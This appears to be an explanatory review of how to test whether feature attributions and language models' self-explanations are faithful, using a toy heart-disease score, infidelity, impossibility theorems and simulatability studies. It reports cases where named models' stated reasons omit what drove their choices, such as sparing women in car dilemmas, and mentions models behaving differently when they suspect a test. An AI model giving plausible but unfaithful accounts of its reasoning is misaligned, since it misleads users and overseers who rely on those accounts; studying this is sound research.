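# Which lessons from feature attribution evaluation transfer to natural-language self-explanations

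## Attribution maps, self-explanations and faithfulness

Feature attribution and self-explanation are two ways of explaining why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. A feature attribution method scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The parts might be words in a review, pixels in a photograph or entries in a medical record. For images, the scores form a heatmap called a saliency map. A self-explanation is text in which a language model gives reasons for its own output.

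Most of the well-known feature attribution methods date from 2013 to 2017, and from about 2018 researchers began testing whether the scores reflected what the models did. Several popular methods failed, including some whose saliency maps hardly changed when the testers randomised the model's weights. The same question now applies to the explanations that language models write. These models will explain almost any answer on request, whereas attribution takes a great deal of computation on models with hundreds of billions of parameters (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026, *From Plausible to Actionable*). Gradient-based methods also need access to a model's internals, which the makers of proprietary models often withhold (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and Arcuschin, 2026) analysed 1,000 recent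 papers about chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. About 21.7% of them based a pipeline or a safety argument on the assumption that this text was the model's actual reasoning.

### A toy diagnosis model

A model with three inputs is enough to show what an explanation can get right and wrong. It scores a patient for heart disease:

score = 0.6 × age + 0.3 × chest pain + 0.1 × cholesterol

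Each input is 1 if the patient has the risk factor (advanced age, chest pain, high cholesterol) and 0 if not. The diagnosis is positive when the score is 0.5 or above.

A patient with all three factors scores 1.0. Removing cholesterol lowers the score to 0.9, removing chest pain lowers it to 0.7, and removing both lowers it to 0.6, but the diagnosis stays positive each time. Removing age alone lowers the score to 0.4 and flips the diagnosis. Every patient with the age factor scores at least 0.6 and every patient without it scores at most 0.4, so the decision depends only on age, even though the score depends on all three inputs.

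### What an attribution score means

The simplest attribution method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for image classifiers with a single backward pass. A large value means that a small change to that pixel would change the class score a lot. For the toy score, the gradient is the three weights.

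A gradient can mislead because it describes the model at only one point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input does, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the network's only input gets no credit for the output. The paper's remedy, integrated gradients, uses a baseline input that represents absence, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from the baseline. The scores add up to the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline, so a score of 0.3 means that the feature accounts for 0.3 units of that difference.

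*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which treats the model as a black box. LIME switches off random parts of the input, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. A LIME score is a slope in that linear model and holds only near the original input. In the paper's illustration, sneezing and headache count towards a diagnosis of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

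SHAP scores features using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from the model's average output, reveal the features one at a time, record how much the expected output changes at each step, and average each feature's changes over every possible order. A feature's score is therefore its share of the gap between the average output and the output for the input being explained. For a linear model with independent inputs, the score is w(x − E[x]), the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average.

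For the patient with all three risk factors, the arithmetic comes out like this:

| Method | Age | Chest pain | Cholesterol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the score | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of no risk factors | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| SHAP, half of all patients have each factor | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| SHAP, as above but nine in ten have the age factor | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
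| LIME on the score | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| LIME on the yes/no decision | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All six rows are correct. In the fourth, age drops below chest pain because nearly everyone in that population has the age factor, so it explains little of why this patient scores above average. Age is still the only factor whose removal flips the diagnosis. The last row differs from the one above it because LIME is explaining the decision, which follows age exactly. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that any attribution's scores are meaningful only relative to assumptions such as the choice of baseline and the definition of an "absent" feature. They want studies to report these choices along with the heatmap.

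### Kinds of self-explanation

Two of the four main kinds of self-explanation are chain of thought, which comes before the answer, and post-hoc rationales, which come after it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) collected both from the same question-answering models, using one prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning first and another that asked for the answer and then a short justification. A language model generates each word from the text so far, so reasoning written before the answer can influence it, but a rationale written afterwards cannot.

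The third kind is a list of the input words that mattered, in effect an attribution that the model writes for itself. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) compared such lists from ChatGPT with LIME and with occlusion, which removes parts of the input and measures the effect. On a sentiment task, the lists did about as well as the older methods on faithfulness tests but picked out quite different words. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) also tested a variant in which the model blanks out the important words directly.

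A self-written counterfactual is an edited input that the model says would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have to change, and the model replies that it would have predicted low risk at 110. An evaluator can test this by giving the model the edited patient description. The edit is valid if the prediction flips, and minimal if no smaller edit would flip it. The evaluator has to use a new conversation since, as Madsen and colleagues warn, a chat model may otherwise give the opposite answer only because the user has just asked for it. For the toy patient, removing age is valid and minimal, removing all three factors is valid but tells the clinician very little, and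 removing chest pain is invalid.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate three kinds of self-explanation with one example. A model reads a review that describes a product as expensive but useful and of high quality, and predicts whether the customer will buy it. In the chain of thought, the model weighs the price against the two merits and concludes that the customer will buy. The word list contains the same three points. The counterfactual rewrites the review so that the product is not very useful, which changes the prediction to no purchase.

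The important difference between attributions and self-explanations is where their content comes from. Format is a poor way to tell them apart. Hong and Roth turned attribution scores into sentences by inserting the top-scoring passage into a fixed template, and a model's own word list can look exactly like the output of LIME. An attribution is computed by a fixed procedure outside the model, which returns one number for every feature. With the same model, input and settings, the numbers are the same each time, apart from some sampling noise in methods like LIME.

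A self-explanation is a sample of the model's own output. A second request may produce a different text, and the text has no set format, so it may mention every feature, one, or none. Researchers disagree about whether it helps that the explanation comes from the model itself. Madsen and colleagues observe that the same weights produce the answer and the explanation, so the model could in principle draw on whatever drove its decision. They add that it might not need to, because if a model both decides and explains as people do, its explanations would match its decisions without any self-knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues are more doubtful because they see an explanation as another prediction, made without information about how the model reached the first one.

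Free text can also bring in reasons from outside the input. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of datasets of human-written explanations, gives the example of two sentences about a white race dog, one placing it on a track and the other in its yard. The task is to recognise that they contradict each other, and the written explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." That fact appears in neither sentence. An attribution could only assign credit to words like "track" and "yard", so prose is better for tasks that need background knowledge. Prose is also harder to test. If a model justifies the toy diagnosis by a family history that isn't in the patient's record, an evaluator can't delete it and check whether the diagnosis changes.

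### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how well it reflects what produced the model's output, and its plausibility is how well it convinces people or matches the reasons they would give. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece that much of the later work cites, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that researchers routinely confused the two and asked them to state which one they were measuring.

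A faithful explanation of the toy patient's diagnosis would be "The diagnosis is positive because of the patient's age. Without that factor it would have been negative, whatever the chest pain and cholesterol." A plausible but unfaithful one would be "The patient has chest pain and high cholesterol, which together point to heart disease." A doctor might well prefer the second, but the diagnosis stays positive when both factors it names are removed and turns negative when age, which it omits, is removed. The second explanation partly accounts for the score, since chest pain and cholesterol supply 0.4 of the total 1.0, but it doesn't explain the decision. An evaluator therefore has to settle beforehand whether an explanation should account for the score or the decision.

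Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and make better decisions, even though none of the maps reflected how the model worked.

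*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that the word "faithful" covers when applied to self-explanations. Explanatory faithfulness means that the text reflects how the model reached its decision, including the factors that influenced it. Causal faithfulness means that the answer depends on the text. A chain of thought could have either property without the other. For example, the answer might depend on the written steps even though they omit a bias that shaped them.

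The toy explanations are easy to judge because the rule is written out. Nobody has such a rule for a large neural network, and asking people for the right explanation does not solve the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. People can only give their own reasons for the right answer. Comparing a model's explanation with those reasons tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, and it provides no reference for wrong answers, which also need explaining.

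Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that a prediction is one number while an attribution has one unknown per input feature, so infinitely many sets of scores fit the prediction. Human annotations of images do not show which set is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the practice of drawing a box around the object and measuring how much of the attribution falls inside. On a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, their method also highlighted pixels on the leaf, which may really have helped the network.

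Correct reference labels for self-explanations may not hold for another model, or for the same model after further training. Cheah and colleagues note that a phrase that changes one model's decision may be noise to another, so they had to build a separate dataset for each model. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) needed faithful examples for training but treats fully faithful ones as unavailable. It instead uses "pseudo-faithful" explanations built around the word that a feature attribution method ranks as most influential. Feature attribution then serves as the reference for self-explanations, despite the doubts about attribution itself.

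### Three assumptions behind faithfulness tests

When the correct explanation isn't known, researchers look for signs that an explanation is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the existing tests and found that they rest on three assumptions. They presented these assumptions as the field's working definition of faithfulness and left open whether the assumptions are true.

The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An explanation method is therefore unfaithful if it explains two models with the same predictions differently. Suppose a second diagnosis program looks only at age but agrees with the toy model on all eight possible patients. Under this assumption, the two programs reason in the same way, so a method that credits chest pain in the first but not in the second is unfaithful. Many people would say that the method's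 explanations reflect a real difference between the programs. Sundararajan and colleagues have a similar requirement, implementation invariance, but they apply it to networks with equal outputs for every input. If the output is the score, the two programs have different outputs, so this requirement allows their explanations to differ.

The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Suppose the patient with all three risk factors and another who lacks only the high cholesterol, a minor difference, both get a positive diagnosis. An explanation that attributes the first diagnosis to age and the second to chest pain is then suspect. For images, one such test adds a constant shift to the input and checks whether the explanation changes while the decision stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that these tests are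 hard to carry over to language, because words can't be changed by a tiny amount the way pixels can.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. It justifies testing an explanation by erasing the parts it ranks highest, which should change the decision. The toy score satisfies the assumption because chest pain adds 0.3 whatever else the patient has. A score equal to the product of two inputs does not, because neither input has any effect when the other is zero. Sarpong and Commey show that when both inputs are 1, integrated gradients splits the credit equally if the baseline is all zeros, but gives it all to the second input if the baseline already contains the first. Jacovi and Goldberg say they do not necessarily endorse the linearity assumption, and Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of the three assumptions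 holds for language models.

Tests built on these assumptions can refute a method much more easily than they can confirm it. One pair of similar patients with conflicting explanations counts against a method, but confirming it would require checking a very large number of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect a search for counterexamples to nearly always succeed, because an explanation simplifies the model and must be wrong somewhere. They therefore want faithfulness measured by degree, for a particular model and task or a particular region of inputs, so that an evaluator can call an explanation faithful enough for a given use.

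## Scoring an explanation by how well it predicts decisions

An explanation of one decision implies predictions about others. If a model diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, removing age from the input should change the diagnosis, while removing only cholesterol should not. An evaluator can therefore change the input and measure how far off the predictions are. This gives a graded score, as Jacovi and Goldberg asked for. Attributions make numerical predictions, but somebody has to read a self-explanation and work out what it implies, so its score also depends on the reader.

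### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned this idea into a measure for feature attributions. The evaluator first chooses a set of perturbations, which are deliberate changes to the input. For a perturbation I, the attribution scores Φ predict that the output will fall by I · Φ, which is each feature's change times its score, added up. The model's output actually falls by f(x) − f(x − I). Infidelity is the average squared gap between the two:

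infidelity = E[(I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The toy patient has all three risk factors, and we remove one at a time, each with equal probability. Attribution scores of 0.6 for age, 0.3 for chest pain and 0.1 for cholesterol match the model's weights and predict every fall in its output exactly, so their infidelity is 0, the best possible result. The reversed scores predict falls of 0.1 for age and 0.6 for cholesterol, but the real falls are 0.6 and 0.1. The squared gaps for age, chest pain and cholesterol are 0.25, 0 and 0.25, so the infidelity is their average, 0.167.

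These values depend on which factors the evaluator removes and on which output the evaluator measures:

| Factors removed | Output measured | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Score | 0 | 0.167 | 0.087 |
| One at a time | Yes/no decision | 0.087 | 0.420 | 0 |
| All three together | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the reversed scores look perfect because removing everything lowers the output by 1, all three sets of scores add up to 1, and the test doesn't measure how they divide the credit.

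Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known attribution methods are each optimal for some choice of perturbation. If the only perturbation replaces the whole input with a baseline, any scores that add up to the total change in the model's output are optimal, including those from integrated gradients. The gradient is optimal for tiny changes to one feature at a time, and occlusion is optimal for removing one whole feature at a time. The Shapley value is optimal for removing random groups of features, with particular weights for groups of each size.

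These methods agree on the toy score because the model is linear, but they disagree when features interact. Suppose the output is the product of two inputs, both equal to 1. Removing either input lowers the output by 1, so occlusion gives each a score of 1. Removing both also lowers the output by 1, but the occlusion scores predict a fall of 2. The Shapley values, 0.5 each, correctly predict the effect of removing both inputs but underestimate the effect of removing either one by 0.5. No pair of scores correctly predicts all three removals, so an attribution's faithfulness depends on the set of changes chosen to test it.

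Some sets make more sense than others. Yeh and colleagues argue that removing scattered pixels from a photograph tells an evaluator little, because the neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, and they remove square patches instead. (Their paper's other measure, max-sensitivity, concerns the stability of explanations.)

### The impossibility theorems

People usually use feature attributions to answer a specific question. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, a problem known as algorithmic recourse. A hospital wants to know whether its X-ray classifier responds to a watermark it should ignore. Both questions are about how the model's output changes when one feature changes near its current value. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods cannot reliably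 answer them.

The family consists of methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input being explained and the average output over a baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and users often take this as a reason to trust them.

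The main theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of possible models must include models that behave in either of the ways under consideration inside the neighbourhood and follow a simple piecewise linear shape outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

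Now suppose a user looks at the scores and decides between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". Specificity is the user's worst-case chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of rejecting it when the second is true. The theorem is:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already meets this limit.

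For example, suppose a loan model uses only income, and its output is 0.5 for this applicant and 0.4 on average. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference, so income gets a score of 0.1. The output could rise or fall with income near the applicant's position and still average 0.4, depending on its values at other incomes. Income gets the same score either way, so the applicant cannot tell from the score whether a higher income would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both.

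The plain gradient does not have this problem for questions about small enough changes, because it depends only on how the model behaves close to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients also depend on the baseline, which may be far away, so a score of zero from either method does not prove that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on survival results.

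The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that attributions also fail on more ordinary models. For a family of simple one-feature curves with random coefficients, they prove that the sign of the score is wrong between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the attributions with what happened when they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

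Linear models, including the toy score, are an exception because all of these methods recover how a linear model behaves. Simplicity alone does not make a model an exception. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that score groups of features instead of single ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should state the end task before they choose a method, and that they can then often skip attribution and query the model. For example, users might ask whether changing any one of ten watermark pixels by 5% can move the model's output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 queries give no false alarms and catch over 90% of real effects. The theorems do not cover self-explanations, which have no scores to add up. The advice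 still applies to them, because "the decision was mainly about income" is compatible with the output either rising or falling as income rises.

### From attribution scores to observers

A prose explanation has no number to compare with the model's output, so researchers give the explanation to an observer, who uses it to predict the model's decisions on counterfactual inputs, which differ from the original input in one or a few known ways. An explanation's simulatability is how well the observer predicts those decisions.

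Suppose an observer knows that the toy patient with all three risk factors got a positive diagnosis, and must predict the diagnosis for the other seven possible patients. With no explanation, the observer might assume that any two factors are enough, and would get five of the seven right. Given the faithful explanation, that age alone determined the diagnosis, the observer would get all seven right. Given the plausible explanation, that chest pain and high cholesterol together point to heart disease, the observer would expect a positive diagnosis only for patients with both, and would get three right.

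An observer can often guess a model's behaviour without help, so an explanation should be scored by how much it improves those guesses. Hase and colleagues' *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) measured this gain in accuracy. The "leakage" in its title refers to explanations that give the answer away. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, defined a counterfactual version of the test for language models. A person reads the input, output and explanation, forms a mental model, and uses it to predict the output for a new input or makes no prediction. An explanation is general if it reveals how the model treats other inputs, and precise if the resulting predictions are correct. A vague explanation may barely reduce precision but still lack generality.

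Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only with the explanation, but later studies again compared it with accuracy without one. In Hong and Roth's study, the observer first sees the original question, the model's answer and a new question about the same passage, then sees the same material again with the explanation. Their earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), did this with both people and language models as observers.

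Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, combined these ideas in a measure called Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.30. The explanation has removed 30% of the observer's errors. An NSG of 1 means the observer now predicts everything correctly, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative value means it made the predictions worse. For the toy observer, NSG is 1 with the faithful explanation and −1 with the plausible one.

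### What Normalized Simulatability Gain found

Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used seven datasets, each with a yes/no question or a choice between two options. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their company, income, responses to a bank's marketing, and dilemmas for self-driving cars. They drew 1,000 pairs from each dataset, each consisting of an original input and a counterfactual.

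Except in the car dilemmas, the counterfactuals were real records from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. A template turned each record into a short description. Five language models then acted as observers and predicted the answer to each counterfactual, with and without the explanation.

Explanations from all 18 models helped. Average accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. Some of the results, in per cent:

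| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

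An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it, which happened in roughly 5 to 15% of cases. All five might also have been wrong without the explanation, so the figure probably includes some cases that were just hard to predict.

In one of the clearest examples, GPT-5.2 had to choose what a car with failed brakes should do. The car could carry on into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, and explained that keeping to the current course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the genders, that principle should have led it to carry on again, but it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. Both models spared the women each time, and neither gave that as a reason.

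In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and explained that this was mainly because she was an executive. It predicted that a Black, divorced woman with the same job did not. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status. Both features changed at once, so this pair shows that the explanation left out something important, but not which of the two it was. Across the income data, changes to race, sex or age did not make highly misleading explanations more common.

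The averages also hide large differences between topics. NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes data and 6.0% on the car dilemmas. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored −30.4% on the car dilemmas, meaning that an observer would have predicted its moral choices better without its explanations.

NSG rose with every step in size in the Qwen family, but Gemma's best result came from its second-smallest model, and the proprietary models showed no clear trend. More reasoning before the answer raised NSG slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and made no measurable difference for GPT-5.2. In the Qwen family, the models' explanations for users had a higher NSG than their chains of thought, perhaps because the chains of thought were about five times as long and gave the observers more to sift through. The tests date from January 2026, so the figures may not hold for models released since then.

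Randomness explains only part of the remaining error. No observer can fully predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues estimated the best possible NSG by asking two models each counterfactual question many times and always predicting the most common answer. The maximum was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but both models' explanations scored about 35%.

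### How the observer changes the score

The same explanation can score differently with different observers. Suppose the toy observer initially assumes that every patient gets the same diagnosis as the first one. That guess is right for three of the seven patients, and the observer also gets three right with the plausible explanation, so the explanation's NSG is 0 instead of −1. An observer with enough medical knowledge to guess that age alone determines the diagnosis would get all seven right without an explanation, and NSG would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

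Explanations raised the accuracy of one observer in the NSG study, Qwen 3 32B, from 65.0% to 76.9%, and that of another, Gemini 3 Flash, from 79.4% to 84.2%. The formula gives an NSG of about 34% for Qwen and 23% for Gemini. The study's five observers largely agreed on which models explained themselves best, so rankings are safer to compare across studies than NSG values.

Part of the gain came from fewer false predictions that the model's answer would change. When the answer had stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues count this as a benefit of the explanations, and it may be. But a text that only made the original answer sound firm might have a similar effect, which is a reason to compare self-explanations with explanations by other models.

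The measured gain also depends on what the observer sees before the explanation. In the main test, the observer already knows the model's answer to the original question. When the researchers hid that answer in the no-explanation condition, the smallest Qwen model went from the lowest gain in its family to the highest. That model gave nearly the same answer to everything, so the observer learned a lot from seeing one answer. An evaluator who hides the answer in the baseline would credit the explanation with information that came from the answer.

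An observer may also pay little attention to the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied language models as observers of text classifiers, whose tasks included sorting short biographies by occupation and film reviews by sentiment. The observers saw explained examples and then predicted the classifier's output on new texts. On several datasets, they scored above 0.7 even when given only the category names, with no examples or explanations. The classifier had got half of the test items wrong, so an observer that scored 0.7 gave the same wrong answer as the classifier on at least 40% of those items. It could do this by solving the task itself and finding the same texts difficult.

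Explanations added little to these scores. For the category "dentist", one method's explanation listed words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another's listed words that counted against the category, such as "professor" and "faculty". Both methods had the same average score, 0.712, on the group of occupations that included dentists. Explicitly telling the observer to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse. Explanations helped most clearly with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the observer could not just work out the right answer.

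Poché and colleagues recommend using difficult tasks, including many cases the model gets wrong, and reporting results for several observers. Their observers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so stronger observers might make better use of explanations. In the NSG study, the observer received an explanation of a closely related case, which may partly explain why the gains there were larger.

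### How the counterfactuals change the score

A self-explanation's score depends on the choice of counterfactuals, just as an infidelity score depends on the choice of perturbations. If the counterfactuals differ from the original input in only one feature, the test misses explanations that are wrong about how features work together. If they differ in too many, the observer needs information that the explanation could not be expected to include. Mayne, Kang and colleagues take an example from Chen and colleagues, in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The counterfactual question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even with a perfect understanding of the explanation, an observer would need to know how heavy the model thinks a dollar bill is. In the NSG study, the measured gain fell steadily as the researchers allowed more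 features to differ.

Automatic edits can also produce impossible cases. When Mayne, Kang and colleagues applied an existing method that changes one concept at a time, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's answer about such a patient may reflect the contradiction rather than how it usually decides. Using real records avoids this problem but limits the test to subjects with suitable tables of data. For written questions about social stereotypes, the researchers had a language model write the counterfactuals and told it to keep them possible. NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, far below these models' averages on the main datasets.

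Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for counterfactuals in ordinary use. Their system runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and picks out unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in several ways to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

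The researchers trained models to explain such behaviour and gave the explanations to observers, who predicted whether a particular edit would change it. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. An evaluator who tested only one observer could have reported either result. None of the three tools that read a model's internal activations helped an observer predict better than it could from the conversation alone.

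Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can query the model could run the edit, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, instead of predicting its result. Karvonen and colleagues see their test as a proxy for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so. A high score on ordinary counterfactuals is only indirect evidence about those cases.

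### Comparing the stated reason with a fitted model

Researchers can also check a stated reason against a pattern of decisions without using observers. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) fitted a simple statistical model to a language model's past choices and used it to estimate what drove each new choice. The language model chose between two options, such as two drugs, each with a low, medium or high level of four attributes: efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. It then named the attribute that mattered most.

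The statistical model was a logistic regression, in which the log-odds of choosing option A are

β₀ + Σ βᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is A's lead over B on attribute i, in levels, and βᵢ is the weight that the past choices imply for that attribute. The main driver of a choice is the attribute whose term βᵢdᵢ supports it most. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety has a weight of 1. If A leads by one level on efficacy and two on safety, the terms are 1.5 and 2, so safety is the main driver of choosing A, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

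Across four families of models and three subjects, the regression predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. The attribute the language model named matched the estimated driver only 61.0% of the time. The answers were still far from random, because the models almost never named the thickness of the border on the drug's label when Freedman and Toni substituted it for one of the attributes. Many of the mismatches came from problems where the two largest terms were nearly equal. On these problems, the named attribute differed from the driver 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% where one term was much larger than the others.

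When the regression and the language model's explanation disagree, the explanation could be the correct one. To check, Freedman and Toni took 314 such cases and removed each attribute in turn. Removing the attribute the regression identified as the driver changed the choice in 59.2% of the cases, and removing the one the language model named changed it in 36.0%. The regression was therefore the better guide on average, although the attribute the language model named often mattered as well.

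The method can check a stated reason without relying on an observer's interpretation of it, but it needs hundreds of similar decisions and a short list of possible reasons. It also brings back the linearity assumption, since the regression gives each attribute a fixed weight regardless of the other attributes' values. A language model whose decisions depended on safety only when efficacy was high could describe its rule correctly and still appear wrong.

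## Checking that the explanation depends on the model

An explanation can help an observer even if it doesn't depend on the model that made the decision. A doctor who had never seen the toy diagnosis model could guess that age matters most, and that guess would improve an observer's predictions. Researchers therefore need a separate check of whether the explanation would change if the model changed. For attributions, they can randomize the model's weights and compute the scores again. A language model with randomized weights can't write coherent text, so self-explanations need other tests.

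### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two versions of the check for image classifiers. The first replaces a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones and compares the saliency maps produced before and after. A linear model's gradient would pass, because it changes whenever the weights do. A method whose map stays the same is useless for debugging, because it would produce the same map for a network that had learned nothing.

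Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works down towards the input, destroying more of what the network learned at each step. For Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, this took 17 steps. Independent randomisation scrambles one layer and leaves the others unchanged, which shows which layers a map depends on. They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on a similar collection of clothing pictures.

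The second version still trains the network, but on randomly shuffled labels, until it gets more than 95% of those labels right. The network can do this only by memorising, and on new images it does no better than chance. The test then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, the explanations could not have been about the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

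Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in three ways. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches, a second measure compares edge directions, and rank correlation compares the order of the scores. They calculated rank correlation with and without the scores' signs, which made a large difference. Suppose randomisation turns the toy scores for age, chest pain and cholesterol from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into (−0.6, 0.3, −0.1). The correlation is 1 without signs, because the order is unchanged, but −0.5 with signs, because age drops from first place to last.

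The methods fell into three groups:

| Method | How it works | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change to each pixel | Map changed |
| GradCAM | Gradient at the last convolutional layer, giving a coarse map | Map changed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times pixel value | Map looked similar, but the signed correlation fell to about zero |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient from a baseline, times the pixel's change | Map looked similar, but the signed correlation fell to about zero |
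| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change |

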